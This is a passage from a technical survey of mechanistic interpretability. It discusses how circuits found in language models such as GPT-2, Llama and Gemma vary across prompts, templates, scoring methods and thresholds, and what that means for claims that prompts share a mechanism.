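| Clustering first, then averaging within each group | A, B, E for prompts 1 to 3, and A, C, D for prompts 4 and 5 |

The frequency rule gives the same graph as the first group alone, because that group is the majority. It drops C, which the other two prompts rely on. Averaging keeps both B and C, although no prompt uses both. It also keeps D, which matters on only one prompt, and drops E, which survives on four. Subtracting the contrast removes A, but the model may still need A to do the task, so the remaining graph might not work when run alone.

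The intersection and union of the graphs also depend on the number of prompts. If edges survive independently across prompts, an edge that survives on 95% of prompts has a 0.6% chance of being in the intersection of 100 graphs, and an edge that survives on 1% of prompts has a 63% chance of being in their union. The union can also contain paths that are in none of the individual graphs. If one graph contains the path x → m → u and another contains y → m → v, their union also contains x → m → v and y → m → u.

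*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the path-level work on GPT-2 small, explains why they subtract contrasting texts. A large set of real texts that involve copying will include some that also involve arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, so its combined graph may also contain paths for those skills.

Their rule counts a path on a sample only if it survives for the original text and for neither of two altered texts. This differs from subtracting frequencies. Suppose a path survives at random 60% of the time on any text. Subtracting frequencies gives it a score of 0, but counting sample by sample gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.1. Depending on its survival rate, a path that survives at random can score up to 0.15 without having anything to do with the skill, so the threshold must be above 0.15 to exclude such paths reliably.

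### Lining up the tokens

Combining graphs that record token positions takes an extra step, because the same position can hold different words in different prompts. Counting each word and comma as one token, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has "Mary" at position 2 and ends at position 14. Adding "Yesterday," to the start moves "Mary" to position 4 and the end to position 16. An edge that carries "Mary" to the last token runs from 2 to 14 on the first prompt and from 4 to 16 on the second. Combining the graphs by position number would count this as two edges, each appearing on half the prompts. It would also mix up the names, because position 4 holds the wrong answer, "John", on the first prompt and the right answer, "Mary", on the second.

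Counting back from the end fixes the problem for this pair of prompts, but not for a prompt that replaces "a drink" with "a glass of water". It is safer to label tokens by their role, such as first name, second name, repeated name and last token. This works well for prompts from one template but is hard to apply to ordinary text.

Another option is to ignore positions and record only which heads and MLPs a graph uses, as Ferrando and Voita do when they count how often each head is active. Graphs from texts of any length can then be compared, but a head that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another is counted as doing the same thing both times.

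Attribution graphs raise a similar problem, because a feature can be active on different words in different prompts. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was most active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Based on that prompt alone, the feature could be a detector for the word "is". They had a language model write a few probe prompts with similar structure and length but different content. On these, the feature also responded to "the" and "as", and most strongly to a "the" directly before "capital". They concluded that it promotes the word "capital". When a feature is most active on a function word, their method uses a content word within seven tokens to match the feature across prompts.

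### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms

Many automated methods average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts need different mechanisms. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included addition and entity binding, in which the model has to keep track of which object is where. For example, the model might read that one box contains a key and another contains a rose, then have to name what is in the first box.

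| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit explains the other task, but a single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks explains both. Of that circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found similar results for other pairs of tasks, for GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 7B, and with other scoring methods.

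High faithfulness across a set of prompts doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism, because a circuit is a list of edges and a long enough list can contain two mechanisms. In the five-prompt example, the averaged graph with A, B, C and D might work on every prompt because it contains two mechanisms.

### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

The same mixing can happen inside one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, sentence structure or kind of content. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts of another variant. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately.

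| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated sequence, has no failures. A failure can also be small, since it only has to exceed the noise.

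In one large failure, a circuit found in Qwen 2.5 7B on prompts about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Part of the drop may be because the eighth object is harder to explain with 5% of the edges. Still, a researcher who had tested only prompts about the first object would have overestimated how much of the task the circuit covers.

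One-way transfer, the most common result, is harder to interpret because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something extra, or the two may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts by their edge scores and finding a circuit for each cluster. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, at least 87% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced such a separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues also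 gave the algorithm the number of variants to look for within a task, which a researcher with an unlabelled set of prompts wouldn't know.

### Same heads, different signals

Whether two prompts appear to use the same circuit also depends on whether a method records what passes between components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which traces why a head attends to a particular token, covering the queries and keys that a frozen graph leaves out.

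ACC++ starts from one head attending to one token. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and measures how much each output contributes along the directions that the head's query and key matrices read. Each component's contribution along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The method removes the strongest signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then repeats this for the heads that produced them. It needs only one run of the model and no contrasting prompts.

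On the names task, the circuits for individual prompts formed clusters. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, so a prompt that begins "When Mary and John" may have a different circuit from one that begins "When John and Mary". In Pythia 160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, and Franco and colleagues interpret these differences as different mechanisms for finding the right name.

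They also ran the task in four languages. The languages shared components, but the signals were often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this link is tentative because four languages give only six pairs to compare. Signals can also differ between languages when the method is the same. For example, a head could compare two names the same way in French and English but read them from different directions in the residual stream.

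### Heads that name the task

Prompts with very different wording can share heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They applied the logit lens to each head's output to look for words that describe the task. One head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced words like "cities" for both kinds of prompt. They call such heads lexical task heads.

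Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the lexical task heads were shared between instructions and examples. A head counted for one style of prompt if a word describing the task was among its top ten words on at least 10% of those prompts. These criteria were loose, since a head could have such a word in its top ten on 90% of the instructions but only 10% of the examples and still count as shared. The comparison covered only prompts that the model answered correctly.

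Yang and colleagues also recorded the heads' average outputs on one style of prompt and inserted them into a prompt with no task in it, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect. The heads therefore carry similar information in both styles. The overlap alone wouldn't show this, because the same head can be used for different tasks. The layer-16 head, for example, also produces words like "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

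These heads produced larger outputs on prompts the model answered correctly than on prompts it got wrong, and amplifying them corrected some of the wrong answers. This suggests that prompts can differ in how strongly they activate a shared mechanism. A threshold can make such a difference look like a change of mechanism. With a threshold of 0.1, a head that contributes 0.11 on one prompt and 0.09 on another appears in the first prompt's graph but not in the second's.

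### Word types and domains in Llama 2

Finding information flow routes doesn't require contrasting prompts, so Ferrando and Voita could also look for patterns in ordinary text. They recorded how much each head and MLP in Llama 2-7B contributed at every token of 1,000 sentences from the web, then projected the results onto two dimensions.

Tokens with similar contributions often had the same grammatical type. Function words, such as prepositions and articles, clustered by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words mostly fell into one large group. The first token of a word also had a different pattern from the word's later tokens. The patterns depended more on the current token than on the next one, so part of a graph may describe the last word of the prompt instead of the task.

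Some heads contributed to predictions of many kinds. Heads that focus on the previous token were almost always by far the most important in their layers. Other important heads in the early layers combined the pieces of a word that the tokenizer had split. A circuit for almost any task could include such heads.

In one cluster, 823 of the 826 tokens were the first full stop in a text. Most layers contributed almost nothing at these tokens, and for later tokens the full stop played a similar role to the marker at the beginning of a text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation such as "St." Punctuation that is irrelevant to the task can therefore change a graph.

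Other heads were more specialised. Ferrando and Voita compared web text with English, Russian, Italian and Spanish sentences, computer code, and addition and subtraction problems. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text. Addition, code and languages other than English each relied on different heads. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but several heads were active for only one of the two operations.

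Ferrando and Voita found heads for languages other than English but none specific to a single language. This fits the multilingual results from ACC++, in which languages share heads but often not signals, although Franco and colleagues studied other models. Some of the "addition heads" in Llama 2 may respond to digits rather than add them, since arithmetic problems consist mostly of digits and symbols. Ferrando and Voita didn't remove these heads to see whether the model could still add.

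### Consistent but not specific

Li and Subramani measured how much computation is shared between prompts for the same task and between different tasks. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit contained every node that appeared for at least half of the task's prompts. They call a circuit consistent if its nodes make up most of each prompt's graph. They call it specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

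| Nodes | Scoring method | Typical share of a prompt's graph that recurs | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons were much more task-specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

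The small number of MLP blocks may explain much of the first result for the Gemma models, whose EAP-IG circuits were more than 90% MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a 10% graph has 23 nodes. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two graphs would share at least 20 of them, whatever the task. The graphs' high consistency would then be weak evidence of how the model does a task, and setting so many MLP blocks to zero would probably disrupt any task.

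Prompts share hundreds of neurons even where the percentages are low. In a model with 229,376 neurons, a 10% graph contains about 23,000, and 3.9% of those is about 900. These may be enough to contain the part of the computation that belongs to the task. The names task was an exception, because removing its shared neurons didn't change the accuracy.

Li and Subramani also tested Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal vectors with a small number of active features. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific. Switching from neurons to learned features therefore didn't produce circuits that were both consistent and specific in this model.

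Consistency can also be high before a model has learned the tasks. In OLMo-2-1B, the recurring share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of training. The recurring nodes may be ones that the model uses on all text.

Kervadec and colleagues found that machinery of this kind is common in ordinary text. They compared the graphs for random pairs of Wikipedia passages, keeping 0.1% of the edges in each graph. They counted which heads, MLPs and residual connections each graph used, ignoring token positions. The Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both graphs divided by the number in either, was about 0.5, far above the value they expected by chance. At 0.5, two graphs of equal size share two thirds of their components.

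The passages shared no task beyond predicting the next token, so an overlap of 0.5 between two names prompts wouldn't be evidence of a names circuit. Residual connections and MLPs may also account for much of the overlap. If two graphs contained the same 100 residual and MLP components, but each had 100 heads that the other lacked, their overlap would still be 100/300, or 0.33.

### When different graphs are the same mechanism

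Low overlap between two pruned graphs doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms. Suppose a task needs edge A and either x or y, which carry the same information. A pruning method that removes one edge at a time will keep only one of x and y, and a small difference between prompts could decide which. It might give {A, x} for one set of prompts and {A, y} for another. Their overlap is only 1/3, but each graph works on both sets. The graphs {A, B} and {A, C} would have the same overlap if B were useful only for the first set and C only for the second. Testing each graph on the other set of prompts would distinguish the two cases.

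Makou and colleagues found evidence of the first case in five Pythia models copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands gave at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Replacing internal vectors with those from another band also preserved the behaviour. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, so a difference between two circuits is hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits vary between runs on the same task.

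The same tests could detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. They first confirmed, by removing components, that the two rules depended on different parts of the model. The tests then showed that the circuits for the two rules had different edges and did different things.

The copying study could reliably detect a band-specific advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1), depending on the model. It also didn't test for specialised token positions or features, so its results don't conflict with the language-specific signals in ACC++.

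They also don't rule out the separate mechanisms in Rai and colleagues' study. Asking about the eighth object instead of the first may change what the model has to do, while copying a rare token instead of a common one probably doesn't. The study's results also show that overlap reveals little. The median overlap was 0.55 when only one circuit transferred and 0.54 when both did. It fell to 0.45 when neither did, which is still far above the 0.03 expected for two random graphs with 5% of the edges.

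A circuit that works on two tasks does not necessarily use the same mechanism for both. For example, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and entity binding works on both tasks because it contains parts for each. To show that two sets of prompts share a mechanism, a researcher can test whether the edges shared by their circuits work alone on both sets, as Makou and colleagues did, and whether activations from one set still work in the other.

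### How grain, threshold and metric change the answer

Li and Subramani's results show how much the measured agreement can change without any change to the model or the task.

| Choice | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | Recurring share for heads and MLP blocks, compared with neurons | 88.6% and 3.9% |
| Size of each prompt's graph | Recurring share when keeping 10% of nodes, compared with 30% | 88.6% and 98.0% |
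| Frequency threshold | Recurring share when nodes must appear on 85% of prompts, compared with all prompts | 60.8% and 38.5% |
| Scoring method | Overlap of one task's circuits from two methods, compared with two tasks' circuits from one method | 0.23 and 0.56 |

The figures in the first two rows are medians, and those in the third are means. All rows use EAP-IG, and the last also uses RelP to compare the two methods.

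The most surprising result is in the last row: changing the scoring method changed a circuit more than changing the task did. A researcher who found the names circuit with one method and the addition circuit with the other couldn't attribute the differences between the circuits to the tasks. What replaced a removed component mattered much less here. When Li and Subramani used average values instead of zero, the accuracy losses from removing EAP-IG component circuits correlated at 0.97 with the original results.

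The measure of success also affects whether a circuit seems to transfer. Rai and colleagues' faithfulness score uses the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to a contrasting prompt. Suppose this difference is 4 for the full model and −4 for an empty graph. The table shows what several scores would then mean.

| Faithfulness | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.6 |
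| 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.4 |
| 0.27 | −1.84 |

A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 wouldn't change which of the two answers the graph ranks higher, but a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 would. Measuring accuracy could therefore hide the first drop and make the second look like a complete failure. This is another reason to be careful when comparing Makou and colleagues' results, which use accuracy, with those of Rai and colleagues.

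### One prompt, one template and varied prompts

A graph from one prompt can support the claim that certain edges contributed most to the model's prediction on that prompt and, if an ablation confirms it, that the prediction depended on them. It can also disprove a general claim. For example, if the model completes one names prompt without a particular head, that head isn't necessary for every names prompt.

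One prompt is much weaker evidence of what a node represents than several prompts are. Birardi and Paulo showed this by trying to replace one US state with another inside Gemma 2 2B, so that the model would name the second state's capital. They grouped features by their responses to several probe prompts, then suppressed the original state's features and amplified the new state's. The new capital appeared in the model's continuation for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 4.2% when they chose features only by their influence in the two states' graphs. Grouping worked less well for some other subjects, succeeding 18.9% of the time for painters' first names.

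Testing an edge on many prompts from one template can show that it doesn't depend on particular names or numbers, but not whether it depends on the task or on something else that stays the same in the template. For example, if "Mary" always comes before "John" and John always gives the drink, a circuit found in GPT-2 small may work only for that order. Testing the circuit on new names in the same template wouldn't reveal this, but reversing the order of the names could.

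Varied prompts can support a claim about the task, at least for the kinds of variation they include. The best test is to find a circuit using some templates and run it on others left out of the search. Reporting results for each template separately can reveal failures that an average would hide. If researchers search on all the templates at once, good results on each may only mean that the circuit contains several mechanisms. To show that the circuit is specific to this task and not part of language processing in general, they also have to remove it and check that performance drops less on other tasks.
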